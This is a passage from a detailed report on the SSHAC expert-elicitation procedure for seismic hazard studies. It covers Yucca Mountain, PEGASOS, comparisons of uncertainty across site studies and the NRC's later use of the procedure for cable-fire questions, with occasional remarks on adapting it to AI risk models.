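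### The committee and its reviewers

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members began work in 1993. The members included Allin Cornell, one of the founders of hazard analysis, and Kevin Coppersmith, who later worked on many SSHAC studies. Some sponsors wanted the committee to settle the dispute between Livermore and EPRI. Once Livermore had largely explained the gap between their results, the sponsors asked for a better method instead. The committee decided against a forensic search for past errors.

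Its report, by Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, gives as its most important conclusion that hazard studies differ for procedural rather than technical reasons. The committee identified four weaknesses in earlier practice:

- Nobody had clearly defined the participants' roles, so it was unclear who would answer for the result.
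- Experts who never met could disagree by accident, because they had made different assumptions.
- Experts often finished their models without knowing what those models implied for the hazard.
- Projects had no good way to deal with an outlier, which the committee defined as an expert whose views differ greatly from the panel's and lack good support in logic or data.

The separation of roles addresses all four. In particular, the NRC reports that outliers were a primary reason for creating the TFI, the facilitator in Level 4 studies. Livermore had in effect treated its experts as a sample of scientific opinion, and an outlier can easily distort a sample of five. Under the committee's scheme, an expert with an unusual model could still argue for it, but would also have to weigh it fairly against the others. If an expert refused, the TFI could stop weighting the experts equally.

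This is risky because an unusual view may be right. The committee's definition guards against that by requiring that an outlier's view be poorly supported as well as far from the rest of the panel's, but someone has to judge the support. The Livermore case shows that one expert can raise the mean a great deal. It doesn't show that the expert was wrong, because the panel had no workshop in which to test the outlier's reasons.

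While the committee worked, a National Research Council panel reviewed its drafts. The NRC had asked for comments along the way so that the panel would catch any serious flaws early. The panel worried that close involvement would compromise its objectivity, and agreed to interact only at arm's length. Reviewers in SSHAC studies now face the same conflict between commenting early and staying objective.

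The panel liked the TFI idea and the way it had worked in two of the committee's workshops on ground motion, where the experts reached broad agreement. It also thought it important for experts to understand the difference between proponents and evaluators. But it had several reservations:

- It was not sure that experts could really assess the views of the whole informed community on every issue.
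- Level 4 studies would be expensive, and the report gave the impression that they were the key to success in general.
- Some of the statistical methods were more sophisticated than the data justified. The panel thought that combining opinions by judgment might be at least as valid as using a formula.
- The committee said it had reviewed many earlier studies, but it cited only Livermore and EPRI and did not show in detail how its lessons followed from them, although the panel had asked it to.

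The last reservation matters most for anyone who wants to use these expert roles elsewhere. The committee had a strong explanation for one failure and a plausible remedy, but in 1997 it had little evidence that the remedy worked. Even so, *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) suggested that the principles would apply just as well to volcanoes, floods, nuclear plant safety and climate change.

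### Yucca Mountain

The first big tests took place at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the Department of Energy planned to bury radioactive waste. A study of earthquakes there began in 1994, before the committee had finished its guidance, but it followed the draft, and some of the same people worked on both. The study ended in 1998 and counts as a Level 4 study.

Six teams of three experts described the earthquake sources, and seven individual experts assessed ground motion. They could draw on 15 years of local research, including more than 50 trenches that geologists dug to find traces of past earthquakes. To keep the roles apart, the organisers issued hats labelled "evaluator", "proponent" and "TFI".

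The facilitators asked the ground-motion experts for numerical estimates rather than opinions about models. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of asking for the median peak acceleration 4 km from a certain kind of magnitude 6.5 earthquake. An expert's answers to such questions form an ordinary probability distribution, but a complete model requires an enormous number of answers. In the later Swiss study, the experts instead put weights on whole models. This was easier to do and to follow, although it is less clear what a weight on a model means. An AI panel would face the same choice between having experts estimate the probability at a node and having them weight the different ways of estimating it.

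When analysts extended the earthquake study's results to a yearly frequency of one in a hundred million, they got extremely large ground motions. Ground-motion models usually describe the scatter of shaking with a distribution that has no upper limit, so at a low enough frequency the models will produce almost any level of shaking, whether or not rock can transmit it. The study's eighteen source experts, seven ground-motion experts, facilitators and review panel had not prevented the problem. The Department of Energy then funded a five-year programme to look for physical limits on ground motion. At a workshop in 2008, Coppersmith concluded that sponsors and facilitators should think through beforehand how people will use the results, including at such low frequencies.

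Yucca Mountain also provides the nearest thing to a repeated Level 4 study. In 1996 a panel of ten experts, chosen from 70 candidates, estimated the chance that a volcano would disrupt the buried waste. New magnetic surveys then suggested unknown volcanic rock might lie under the nearby valleys. The Department of Energy drilled to find out, and a panel of eight produced a completely new assessment in 2008. The NRC reports that the center, body and range of the new distribution were very similar to those of the old one, despite the new data and 12 more years of research.

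The agreement between the two panels is encouraging, since a sponsor does not want an answer that changes with every panel. But six of the eight experts on the second panel had served on the first, and the same people facilitated both. A new panel with new facilitators would have been a much stronger test. Agreement also does not show that either panel was correct.

In the second volcano study, the Department of Energy declined to follow the regulator's guidance to record each expert's first assessment and the reasons for any later change. Hanks and colleagues support this decision because experts who have to justify every change may become attached to their first answers. That concern is reasonable, but without the record nobody can compare the experts' judgments before and after the workshops to see how the discussion changed them.

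### PEGASOS

In Switzerland, the nuclear safety regulator, now called ENSI, asked the owners of four nuclear plants to update their hazard estimates with a Level 4 study. The project, PEGASOS, finished in 2004 and was the first SSHAC study outside the United States.

PEGASOS had three panels. Four teams of three experts assessed earthquake sources, five individual experts assessed ground motion in rock, and four other individual experts assessed site response, meaning how the soil and rock directly under each plant change the shaking. The experts came from across Europe, but the TFIs were American because nobody in Europe had comparable experience.

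The ground-motion panel seems to have worked well. Julian Bommer, who was on it, said that none of its members would have described themselves as mainly ground-motion modellers before the project. So they had no models of their own to defend and avoided the difficulty of switching from proponent to evaluator. But Bommer also thought that replacing any one of them with certain other European seismologists could have sabotaged the process. If so, the good result depended on who happened to be on the panel as well as on its rules.

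Several other things went wrong:

- **Late information.** The ground-motion panel learned about parts of the source panel's work only late in the project, which created extra work and delay. Bommer said that the change the experts most wanted was earlier and more detailed information about which issues affected the hazard, because they had spent too much time on secondary ones.
- **Judgment in place of data.** The site-response experts had to judge the properties of the ground under the plants as well as how it would respond to shaking. The NRC concluded that more measurements at the sites would probably have been a better use of resources.
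- **Distant sponsors.** The regulator hired the peer reviewers, who reported to it and not to the project's managers. This made them more independent of the people paying for the study, but the plant owners did not follow the work closely and had little understanding of how the experts were reaching their results.

The owners had reason to object to the results, because the mean hazard was higher than in studies from about 15 years earlier. NAGRA, the waste-disposal organisation that managed PEGASOS, re-examined those studies and concluded that most of the increase came from their inappropriate treatment of the random variability of shaking and from a calculation error.

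In 2005 Jens-Uwe Klügel, of the Gösgen nuclear plant, published an attack on PEGASOS in the journal *Engineering Geology*. His central charge was that the SSHAC procedure leads to an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties". He also sought to validate the PEGASOS results against other calculations of the hazard, and found that they compared badly.

There is some mathematics behind the complaint about accumulation. Suppose that uncertainty about the hazard follows a lognormal distribution, so that its logarithm is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Then

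$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

and a wider distribution has a higher mean even if the median stays where it is. If only one panel contributes uncertainty, with σ = 0.8, the mean is 1.4 times the median. If three panels each contribute that much independently, their variances add, σ becomes 1.39 and the mean is 2.6 times the median. So experts who exaggerate their uncertainty, perhaps because the organisers keep urging them to consider more alternatives, will also exaggerate the mean hazard.

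C. Sprecher, who had also worked on PEGASOS, told the 2008 workshop that experts in a Level 4 study seemed to be rewarded for adding branches to their logic trees and harassed if they had few.

However, the formula does not show that the PEGASOS experts exaggerated. If all three kinds of uncertainty are real, they should accumulate, and a study that leaves some out will produce a mean that is too low. The size of the final mean cannot show whether each panel's range was wider than the evidence justified.

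Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*, replied that Klügel had misunderstood the role of uncertainty in hazard analysis. They also rejected the validation exercises. They regarded these as just more hazard calculations, often based on questionable assumptions, and in their view the various results had no particular significance. They complained that Klügel had published before the PEGASOS report was public, so most readers could not judge his criticisms.

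Musson and his co-authors are persuasive on validation. If a second calculation rests on doubtful assumptions, disagreement with it is not much evidence against the first. But this leaves PEGASOS without an external test too. NAGRA's explanation of the increase is useful because other people can check for a calculation error, but it explains only why the old results were too low, not whether the new range was the right width. Both sides had a stake in the study. Klügel worked for one of the plants that had paid for it and would have to act on it, and Musson's co-authors included Bommer and others who had helped to produce it.

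The regulator, ENSI, took a position between the project's critics and its defenders, though closer to the defenders. On its *PEGASOS* page, ENSI describes its assessment as mainly positive but says refinements could reduce the "substantial spread" of the results. The plant owners began a refinement project in 2008. According to Renault's *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants*, the aim was to reduce the uncertainties with more data and advances in science, especially in ground-motion modelling. The project collected new information about the ground under the four plants, updated the earthquake catalogue and brought in newer ground-motion models.

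The owners kept the Level 4 procedure for this work despite the criticism. Klügel (2016), in *Understanding site-specific PSHA results by hazard deaggregation into site intensities*, dates the whole effort from 1998 to 2015, after which specialists at the plants had to apply the final results. ENSI later required new safety cases for the plants because of updated hazard assumptions. Because the procedure stayed the same, the refinement mainly changed the evidence the experts worked from. This suggests that some of the original spread came from a lack of measurements, which no arrangement of roles could have supplied. It does not rule out Klügel's suspicion that the procedure also added to the spread.

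### Why practice moved to Level 3

The 1997 report concentrated on Level 4 and gave little guidance on how to run a Level 3 study. EPRI was the first to call its own study Level 3, in its 2004 update of ground-motion models for eastern North America. EPRI thought Level 2 was inadequate because the models would affect every nuclear site in the region, but it wanted to avoid the cost of Level 4.

The project didn't keep the expert roles clearly separate. A very small integration team was responsible for the result and presented its models to a panel of outside experts, who served as proponents, for review at several workshops. Hanks and colleagues thought the project ended up between Levels 3 and 4 as a result. The NRC observed that the outside experts kept acting as proponents because nobody had made them members of the team or asked them to take ownership of the final model. Later projects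 used larger teams and made every member responsible for the whole result.

An earlier trial, sponsored by the NRC, tested the TFI's role on earthquake sources around two nuclear plants in the southeastern United States. The experts began with quite different maps of the sources. After long discussion, they found that some of the differences were only apparent, and agreed on a single map that incorporated everyone's opinions. The NRC says that this narrowed the range without coercion, and that the process was very similar to the work of a modern Level 3 team. The trial shows that experts can reach agreement under a skilled facilitator, but not whether the narrower range was more accurate. A panel can also lose real uncertainty in this way.

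The *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* was the largest early example of the newer kind of Level 3 study. A team of about 15 seismologists, geologists and hazard analysts built one model of the earthquake sources for the whole region, with eight peer reviewers and three main workshops. The new model replaced the source models that Livermore and EPRI had produced in the 1980s. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI jointly sponsored the study, partly so that regulators and utilities would not end up with rival results again.

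A Level 3 study at Thyspunt, on the coast of South Africa, served a single proposed nuclear plant. It had separate teams for earthquake sources and ground motion, and six reviewers with long SSHAC experience. The participants came from South Africa, Europe and the United States. Early on, they identified the new data that would most reduce the uncertainty in the hazard and set up a programme to collect them, which addressed one of the weaknesses of PEGASOS. South Africa's regulator had no guidance on conducting hazard studies, and the project chose the SSHAC method because American regulators accepted it. That acceptance is a good practical reason for a plant owner to use the method, but it is not evidence that the results are accurate.

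Level 4 studies had become unpopular mainly because they were expensive and slow. Hanks and colleagues report that they could take three to four years, with short bursts of activity separated by long gaps in which experts forgot what they had learned. Responsibility was also divided, with each expert answering for one model and the TFI for the combination. Some sponsors preferred a single team that could explain and defend everything.

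Level 3 studies can also be slow, though. The one for the central and eastern United States ran from April 2008 to December 2011, more than a year past its planned end, and covered only the earthquake sources. It isn't fair to compare it directly with the Level 4 studies because it covered a much larger area, but most of the time may go into collecting data and building models, which both levels require.

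In 2009 Hanks and colleagues still thought that Level 4 gave greater assurance, because several separate evaluators would produce several estimates of the uncertainty. The NRC later came to view Levels 3 and 4 as equally good, based on experience with running the studies rather than a side-by-side trial. An AI project can reasonably conclude that one well-supported team is more practical than a panel of separate evaluators, but it cannot assume that the team's distribution will be as good.

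Hanks and colleagues acknowledge that the only way to check whether a study has captured the views of the informed community would be to repeat it with different experts, and perhaps different facilitators, which nobody had done. Different experts would be hard to find. Hanks and colleagues estimate that only five or six specialists in the United States stand out as leaders in ground motion, and say that the same people had appeared in study after study for 20 years.

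Livermore and EPRI unintentionally came close to such a test when they studied the same plants with different experts and procedures. Comparing their results uncovered an error that neither group had noticed. Joint sponsorship now saves money and spares regulators from choosing between two answers, but it leaves no second answer to reveal that kind of error.

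## Comparisons of hazard results across studies

Most hazard studies have no second team to check them, so researchers have compared studies of different sites or successive studies of the same site. In 2012 the NRC said it wanted its new guidance to make hazard estimates more accurate and consistent, and to make studies last longer. Estimates are consistent if teams with similar evidence reach similar answers, stable if they change little when someone studies the site again, and accurate if strong shaking occurs about as often as estimated. Estimates can be consistent and stable without being accurate, because a procedure could lead every team to the same wrong answer for decades.

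### Thirty site studies

In the broadest comparison, *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026) measured the uncertainty in 30 studies of 21 sites. They included only studies that had public results and served the design or safety assessment of a particular facility, which ruled out research projects and national maps. Each study also had to report the mean and at least two fractiles, at yearly frequencies between 1 in 475 and 1 in 100,000, with enough of the hazard curve to measure its slope. The results had to cover peak ground acceleration or the response of structures that sway with a period of 0.2 or 1 second. All the facilities were nuclear except one offshore oil platform.

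According to their documents, fourteen of the studies followed the SSHAC guidelines: one at Level 1, three at Level 2, seven at Level 3 and three at Level 4.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas used four measures of uncertainty. In the formulas below, $x_p$ is the level of shaking on the *p*th percentile hazard curve at a fixed yearly frequency, $x_{mean}$ is the level on the mean curve, $z_p$ is the number of standard deviations at which a normal distribution reaches percentile *p*, and *k* is the steepness of the hazard curve on logarithmic axes.

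| Measure | Formula | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| σhaz, the lognormal spread | Slope of the best line through $\ln x_p = \ln x_{50} + \sigma_{haz} z_p$ | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Unc, the logarithmic ratio | $100 \log_{10}(x_{84}/x_{16})$ | 30 to 50 |
| R, the mean-to-median ratio | $x_{mean}/x_{50}$ | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| σμ, the equivalent ground-motion uncertainty | $\sqrt{2 \ln R / k}$ | 0.3 to 0.6 |

The lognormal spread and the logarithmic ratio are almost interchangeable. In a lognormal distribution, the 84th and 16th percentiles lie one standard deviation ($\sigma$) above and below the median on a log scale, so their ratio is $e^{2\sigma}$. A spread of 0.5 therefore makes the 84th percentile about 2.7 times the 16th, which gives a logarithmic ratio of $100 \log_{10} 2.7$, or about 43.

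The same uncertainty spans a much larger factor when expressed as a frequency. On a hazard curve with *k* = 2.5, near the middle of the range in these studies, a factor of 2.7 in shaking corresponds to a factor of $2.7^{2.5}$, or about 12, in yearly frequency. AI risk models estimate frequencies and probabilities, so their ranges are more fairly compared with the factor of 12.

The formula for σμ assumes that all the uncertainty comes from the ground-motion model. An uncertainty of σμ in the logarithm of shaking becomes *k*σμ in the logarithm of frequency, which raises the mean frequency above the median by a factor of $e^{k^2\sigma_\mu^2/2}$. Converting back to shaking gives $R = e^{k\sigma_\mu^2/2}$, and solving for σμ gives the formula in the table. For a typical R of 1.2 and *k* = 2.5, σμ is about 0.38.

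Aldama-Bustos and Douglas prefer σhaz and consider R a poor measure of uncertainty, because a few extreme branches can raise R without widening the rest of the distribution much. But a sponsor whose decision depends on the mean may still care about R.

### How much difference the SSHAC level made

The SSHAC level had little effect on the amount of uncertainty. Level 3 studies had a slightly higher average σhaz than studies outside the procedure, and their values were less scattered, most clearly for 1-second shaking, though Aldama-Bustos and Douglas call the difference marginal in most cases. Much of the extra scatter outside the procedure comes from two studies, and without them the scatter would be close to that of the Level 3 studies. Livermore's 1994 results for the Vogtle plant in Georgia have a σhaz of about 0.9 for peak acceleration and 1.2 for the other two kinds of shaking. A 2022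 study of the Koeberg plant in South Africa reaches 1.2 for the most frequent shaking considered.

Even the remaining difference may have a technical cause. Some teams start from one ground-motion model and scale it up and down to represent uncertainty, which produces less scatter at long periods than combining several published models. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest this choice could explain why the Level 3 results for 1-second shaking are so close together.

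The choice of sites also makes the averages hard to interpret. Eleven of the 16 non-SSHAC studies are for sites in stable continental regions, where data are scarce and uncertainty is usually higher, compared with only one of the seven Level 3 studies. If all the teams had been equally thorough, the non-SSHAC studies should have had wider ranges, but their ranges were slightly narrower on average. So the SSHAC procedure may widen the range by more than the raw averages suggest.

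On the other hand, two of the seven Level 3 entries are for the same nuclear station at Hanford in Washington State. Their results are nearly identical, with an unusually high σhaz of about 0.8 for peak acceleration on hard rock, so the Level 3 average counts this site's high value twice. On the softer ground at the site's surface, σhaz is only about 0.45. With only six Level 3 sites, a single choice, such as whether to count a site twice or which ground condition to use, can change the comparison.

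Publication date is another confounder. Six of the 16 non-SSHAC studies, including the Livermore outlier, came out before the 1997 SSHAC report, while the SSHAC studies necessarily came later. The scatter is fairly constant from 2005 onwards, apart from the Koeberg study.

The SSHAC procedure also influenced later studies conducted outside it. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas point out that regulators set strict requirements for nuclear sites and that some teams borrowed parts of the procedure without claiming to follow it. For example, a 2014 study of Vogtle counts as non-SSHAC, although a Level 3 model of earthquake sources for the whole region was already available. The comparison therefore shows that the SSHAC label makes little difference to the width of the range, but not what would happen if nobody used SSHAC practices.

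The spread in shaking was also about the same for rare and very rare earthquakes, although Aldama-Bustos and Douglas had expected it to grow. Hazard curves usually get steeper as shaking gets rarer, which may partly explain this result, because on a steeper curve the same uncertainty about shaking corresponds to more uncertainty about frequency. For example, if σhaz stays at 0.5 while the slope *k* rises from 1.5 to 3.5, the ratio of the 84th to the 16th percentile of yearly frequency grows from about 4.5 to 33.

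An anonymous referee raised a more basic objection in the published reviews of *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, arguing that a simpler model appears to have less epistemic uncertainty, as the National Research Council's two eastern models had illustrated. The referee wanted to compare only studies with the same degree of simplification, but the authors replied that too little information was public. The objection is sound, and it means two teams can know equally little about a site and still report different values of σhaz.

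### Earlier comparisons

The first comparison of this kind seemed more favourable to the SSHAC procedure. Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*, found similar spreads in the Level 4 studies of Yucca Mountain and Switzerland and the Level 3 study of Thyspunt. At four Swiss sites, PEGASOS gave a wider range than a European hazard model, which they treated as roughly Level 2.

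But a Level 2 study of a planned nuclear waste repository at Bruce, in Canada, had about the same spread as the higher-level studies. Like them, it covered a single site and considered very rare shaking, whereas the European model covered a continent and focused on more frequent shaking. A study's purpose may therefore explain its spread just as well as its SSHAC level does.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas also review a 2024 study in which Valentini and Beltran compared mean-to-median ratios in 33 Level 3 studies. The ratios were reasonably consistent, generally between 1.0 and 1.5, and somewhat higher for shaking at periods of about 0.1 and 1 second. This sample has more Level 3 studies than the thirty-study sample, but no studies at other levels for comparison. The ratios in the thirty-study sample, where most studies were not Level 3, generally fall in the same range.

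All these comparisons concern the width of the distribution, or the distance between its mean and median. Two studies can have equally wide distributions centred on very different hazards. For example, *Methods for evaluating the significance and importance of differences* (Douglas, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) compared five studies of the Beznau nuclear plant site in Switzerland: PEGASOS, its refinement, a Swiss national model, and European models from 2013 and 2020. The spreads were comparable, but the peak acceleration in the 2013 European model was roughly twice that in the other studies, including its 2020 successor, probably because the 2013 model used a ground-motion model for stable continental regions.

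### Sites that teams have studied more than once

The 1997 SSHAC report set a goal of results that would remain stable for five to ten years, or until significant new information appeared. Renault's *Robustness and Stability of PSHA Results* (2017) notes that the NRC's 2012 guidance also describes longer-lasting results as a desirable outcome of Level 3 and 4 studies. The exception for new information makes this goal hard to test, because new data are nearly always available by the time of the next study.

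Beznau is the only site in the thirty-study sample with two Level 4 studies, PEGASOS in 2004 and its refinement in 2013. Renault compared their results for one of the Swiss plants at the soil surface. The median had hardly changed, and the new, narrower range lay within the old one, so Renault considered the results stable and robust. Renault had an interest in that conclusion as managing director of swissnuclear, the organisation behind the refinement.

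Douglas and colleagues reached a different answer in 2024 by comparing mean hazard on rock. For shaking expected once in 475 years, the two studies' yearly frequencies at Beznau differed by about 250%. Robin McGuire had proposed in 2012 that even the best studies can estimate the mean frequency only to within about 25% for shaking expected once in 10,000 years, or 35% for shaking expected once in a million years. He based these limits on differences between experts within the same studies. The difference at Beznau was ten times the 25% limit, though both studies focused on much rarer shaking than the 475-year level.

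Whether the change matters also depends on who uses the estimate. In a simplified calculation, Douglas and colleagues found that the median loss to an unreinforced masonry building in a once-in-475-years event fell from 0.98% of its value under PEGASOS to 0.40% under the refinement. That difference would matter to an insurer, but a modern concrete building designed to either study's hazard estimate would meet the European limit on collapse risk under both estimates. A sponsor who wants stable results therefore has to specify which result should be stable and how much it may change.

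A 1996 seismic hazard study, which predated the SSHAC report, covered the whole **Idaho National Laboratory** site. INEEL's *Recomputation of the Seismic Hazard* (INEEL was the laboratory's earlier name) then used newer ground-motion equations for regions where the crust is stretching, and it estimated less shaking.

The Department of Energy requires a review of the hazard at such facilities at least every ten years. For one of these reviews, the laboratory carried out a Level 1 study in 2016. Kammerer, Coppersmith and colleagues (2017) report in *Development and Application of the Seismic Hazard Periodic Reevaluation Methodology* that the technical basis of the existing hazard study was no longer viable. The new estimates were higher in some cases and lower in others. Two nuclear facilities at the site still did not need an updated study, because their original design was strong enough.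 The old study stayed in force for that reason and not because its estimates had held up, so the length of time a study remains in use is poor evidence that its estimates are stable.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas report that uncertainty usually fell at sites with repeated studies, which they attribute to accumulated data and experience. But the Idaho studies went from no SSHAC level to Level 1 and then to Level 3 as the data improved, so nobody can separate the effect of the procedure from that of the data. The Level 3 study was completed in 2022, and no later study exists to test whether its result is stable.

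**Koeberg** had two studies, two years apart. The 2022 study, which did not follow the procedure, had the extreme uncertainty described above, with an 84th percentile about 11 times the 16th for the most frequent shaking. The enhanced Level 2 study in 2024 had uncertainty close to that of other studies. Many of the same people wrote both reports. The procedure may have helped reduce the uncertainty, since the short gap left less time for new science, but two more years of work may also have helped.

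At Yucca Mountain, by contrast, uncertainty increased. For 1-second shaking expected once in 10,000 years, σhaz rose from about 0.2 in a preliminary 1996 study to about 0.5 in the later Level 4 study. That wider uncertainty is within the usual range, as is that of the South African SSHAC study, which had less uncertainty than its predecessor.

The teams may have corrected ranges that were too wide or too narrow. They may instead have been anchoring, which means staying too close to a number they already knew. Once researchers know the typical range, a team is more likely to question its own range if it is unusual. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas offer their results as a benchmark for new studies but warn about this risk. If teams adjust their logic trees to match the benchmark, the results of later studies will be closer together even if no one has learned more about earthquakes.

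A fair test of stability would also require knowing how long estimates last without the procedure. NRC's *Issue 199* describes how, after new government results in 2004 and applications for new plants, its staff realised that the chance of exceeding the design shaking at some eastern plants was higher than they had thought. Livermore's revised estimates were then 11 years old. Lasting five to ten years would therefore not by itself distinguish SSHAC studies from those done without the procedure.

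### Tests against earthquakes and fragile rocks

None of these comparisons tests accuracy, which requires evidence of the shaking that occurred. Strong shaking is rare at any one site, so researchers can pool many sites across a region, as *Atti del 42° Convegno Nazionale* (2024), the proceedings of an Italian geophysics conference, describes. Renault adds that analysts in regions with few earthquakes need all the available data to build their models, which leaves no independent data for a test.

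Historical records allow a longer test of hazard models. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (2024) compares models for California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France with the shaking people felt in past earthquakes. All five models appeared to predict too much shaking. In simulations, the observed shaking was equally likely to be above or below the prediction, so the chance that five independent models would all be too high is 1 in 32.

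That looks like a systematic error, but the error may not be in the hazard models. Researchers assign intensities from historical accounts of effects on people and buildings, while hazard models predict quantities such as peak acceleration. *Why Seismic Hazard Models Appear to Overpredict Historical Shaking Observations* notes that comparing the two requires a conversion, and that intensity data are uncertain and cover some places poorly. An error in the conversion could make models from several countries all appear to predict too much shaking.

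Instrument recordings don't require that conversion, but they cover short periods. In *Observed ground motions that exceeded design response spectra*, Calderon and Baker (2026) compared recordings from the western United States with four sets of design values, including the shaking expected once in 2,475 years under the 2023 national model, and found multiple recordings that exceeded each set. Many stations give rare shaking many chances to occur, so these exceedances don't show that the model is too low. If 1,000 stations operated for 20 years, we would expect about eight exceedances of the 2,475-year level even if the model were accurate. These would probably cluster, since one large earthquake shakes many stations, so a count well above or below eight could be due to chance.

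Fragile geological features can extend the record by thousands of years. If a precariously balanced rock is still standing, shaking strong enough to topple it has probably not occurred since it became fragile. Suppose a rock has been fragile for 10,000 years and a hazard model predicts shaking strong enough to topple it once every 2,000 years on average. If the model were right, the rock would have had only a 0.7% chance ($e^{-5}$) of surviving. Its survival is therefore strong evidence that the model overestimates the hazard, provided that the rock's estimated age and strength are right. A standing rock is much weaker evidence against a model that underestimates the hazard, because such a model also predicts that the rock will survive.

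The tests against historical shaking and recordings mostly concern national models and design values, so they cannot show whether SSHAC studies are more accurate than others. To find out, researchers would need many sites where both a SSHAC team and another team had made estimates, and enough recordings or fragile rocks to tell which estimates were more accurate.

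## Use of the roles for fires, reactor accidents and floods

The NRC has also tried the SSHAC roles on questions unrelated to earthquakes, such as how often a burning cable accidentally starts a pump. In 2011 its commissioners asked the staff for general guidance on expert judgment. The staff wrote a draft, tested it in three projects and released an early version in 2016, which the AI safety organisation SaferAI has since cited. The NRC published the final version in November 2024 as *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*.

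After reviewing other agencies' methods, the staff based the guidance on the SSHAC procedure. They give conflicting accounts of its earlier use elsewhere, writing in one place that many successful applications have confirmed its value in other fields and in another that few people have adapted it to other hazards. Their best evidence is the three trial projects, because readers can see what happened in them.

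### Seven principles and a change of roles

The guidance sets out seven principles for an elicitation of any size:

1. The panel represents the technical community, including its leading figures and its range of opinion.
2. The panel has intellectual ownership of the result, and its members speak for themselves, not for an employer or sponsor.
3. Experts avoid conflicts of interest as far as practical, and disclose any that remain.
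4. The panel evaluates a broad range of data and models.
5. Experts exchange views before they settle on their judgments, and the project then integrates those judgments into one result.
6. The process has a definite structure, which helps people to interact and reduces bias.
7. The final report openly documents the data, the process, the results and their limits.

Most of the general guidance comes directly from the seismic guidelines, but its first principle calls for a panel that is an adequate sample of the community. The NRC dropped that wording in 2012 because it suggested an opinion poll. The guidance also suggests four to six proponent experts, which is too few for a good sample. If one specialist in twenty holds some view, there is about a three-in-four chance that a random panel of five will include nobody who holds it. The panel can make up for this only by taking seriously the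 views that none of its members holds.

The larger change is that proponents now give the numbers, which in a Level 3 seismic study come from the technical integration team. Each proponent expert evaluates the data and gives an individual judgment, which may be a probability distribution. The proponents challenge one another and can revise their answers. Technical integrators then combine the judgments. A lead technical integrator runs the process, usually chairs the workshops, and settles disputes. Resource experts do the same job as in seismic studies.

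Under the general guidance, the same person defends a judgment and impartially evaluates everyone else's. This is closer to a Level 4 study, except that Level 4 experts must stop acting as proponents before they produce their distributions. Advocates are excluded only from the last step, in which an integrator combines their answers. An integrator who simply averages those answers will pass on any bias the advocates share.

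The change probably makes sense for the questions the NRC meant it for. The guidance is mainly for estimating single quantities, and it refers anyone who has to build a complex physical model, or choose among several, to the seismic guidelines. For the leak rate of a valve, there may be no rival theories for proponents to present. The useful knowledge is experience with valves, so the people who have it can give the number themselves. Many nodes in an AI risk model are also single quantities, but experts may disagree about how a test score relates to the risk of an attack, which is more like a dispute between models.

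### Dual roles, conflicts of interest and reasons not to elicit

Because experts are scarce and budgets limited, one person may fill several roles, as long as everyone always knows which role that person is in. The 2018 seismic guidelines also allow this and report that it has worked well. The NRC is more doubtful in the general guidance, warning that switching completely between roles is psychologically and socially difficult.

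It is also stricter about conflicts of interest than the seismic guidelines, which mostly rely on disclosure. Panels should not elicit judgments from employees of companies that hold or want a nuclear licence, or from people those companies substantially support, unless nobody else has their knowledge. Practice has been looser than the new rule, as the projects below show.

The NRC recommends an elicitation only if a decision or model depends on the answer, the existing information is sparse or disputed, and a better answer would be worth the time and money. Even then, elicitation may be the wrong choice if analysis would handle the uncertainty better, or if there are too few experts to form a panel that represents the field. If someone can collect data instead, they should. NRC reviewers also should not use their own judgment to fill a gap in a company's safety case when they could ask the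 company for the missing information.

Experts on cross-field nodes are scarce, so the condition about too few experts, taken literally, would rule out a formal elicitation for some of these nodes. A sponsor who still needed a number would have to use a less formal method, which is unlikely to be better.

### A handover from electrical engineers to risk analysts

The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had a serious cable fire in 1975. When fire destroys the insulation in a cable, a live wire can touch another wire and start a pump or open a valve. Engineers call the contact a hot short and the unwanted action a spurious operation. Risk analysts need to know how likely a fire-damaged cable is to cause a spurious operation and how long the operation will last.

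EPRI first put this question to a single panel that included specialists in electrical engineering, fire protection, plant shutdown and risk assessment. The NRC and EPRI's *Joint Assessment of Cable Damage and Quantification of Effects from Fire* (2014) describes a second attempt, in which two panels worked in sequence. The first panel, made up of electrical experts, ranked the physical factors that influence how circuits fail, picked out 13 circuit configurations for further study, and noted where test data were lacking, but did not estimate probabilities. The NRC published that panel's findings as a separate volume. The second panel, which had ten members, most of them closer to risk analysis, estimated the probabilities.

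The handover began with a three-day meeting in early 2012, at which project staff explained the electrical panel's findings and the limits of the test data. It also relied on three members of the electrical panel who joined the second panel as its only resource experts. Two of the three were also among the second panel's four proponents, so half of the people giving probabilities had helped to write the findings they were using. These two said which role they were speaking in. More than a year later, the organisers invited the electrical panel to the last day of the final workshop to comment on the preliminary results.

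That invitation is a useful precedent for cross-field nodes. An expert who sees how a colleague from the other field has used their finding may catch a misunderstanding, like the one over "evasive malware", before the result is final. The people who sat on both panels probably helped even more, though an AI project may struggle to find anyone qualified to sit on both.

The rest of the project was close to a Level 3 seismic study, although the NRC and EPRI called it an enhanced Level 2. Four integrators combined the proponents' estimates, and three reviewers attended the workshops. The panel had five members from the NRC and national laboratories and five from the nuclear industry, which balanced the two sides' interests but did not remove them. One reviewer worked for Constellation Energy, which owns nuclear plants.

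Several things went wrong even so, according to the NRC:

- **Meaning.** The electrical panel's report defines a spurious operation, but the second panel had no common understanding of the term at first and needed considerable discussion to reach one.
- **Missing data.** Some members did not want to give probabilities for circuits that nobody had tested, even when they had opinions about how those circuits would behave. The panel grouped some cases together and left others out.
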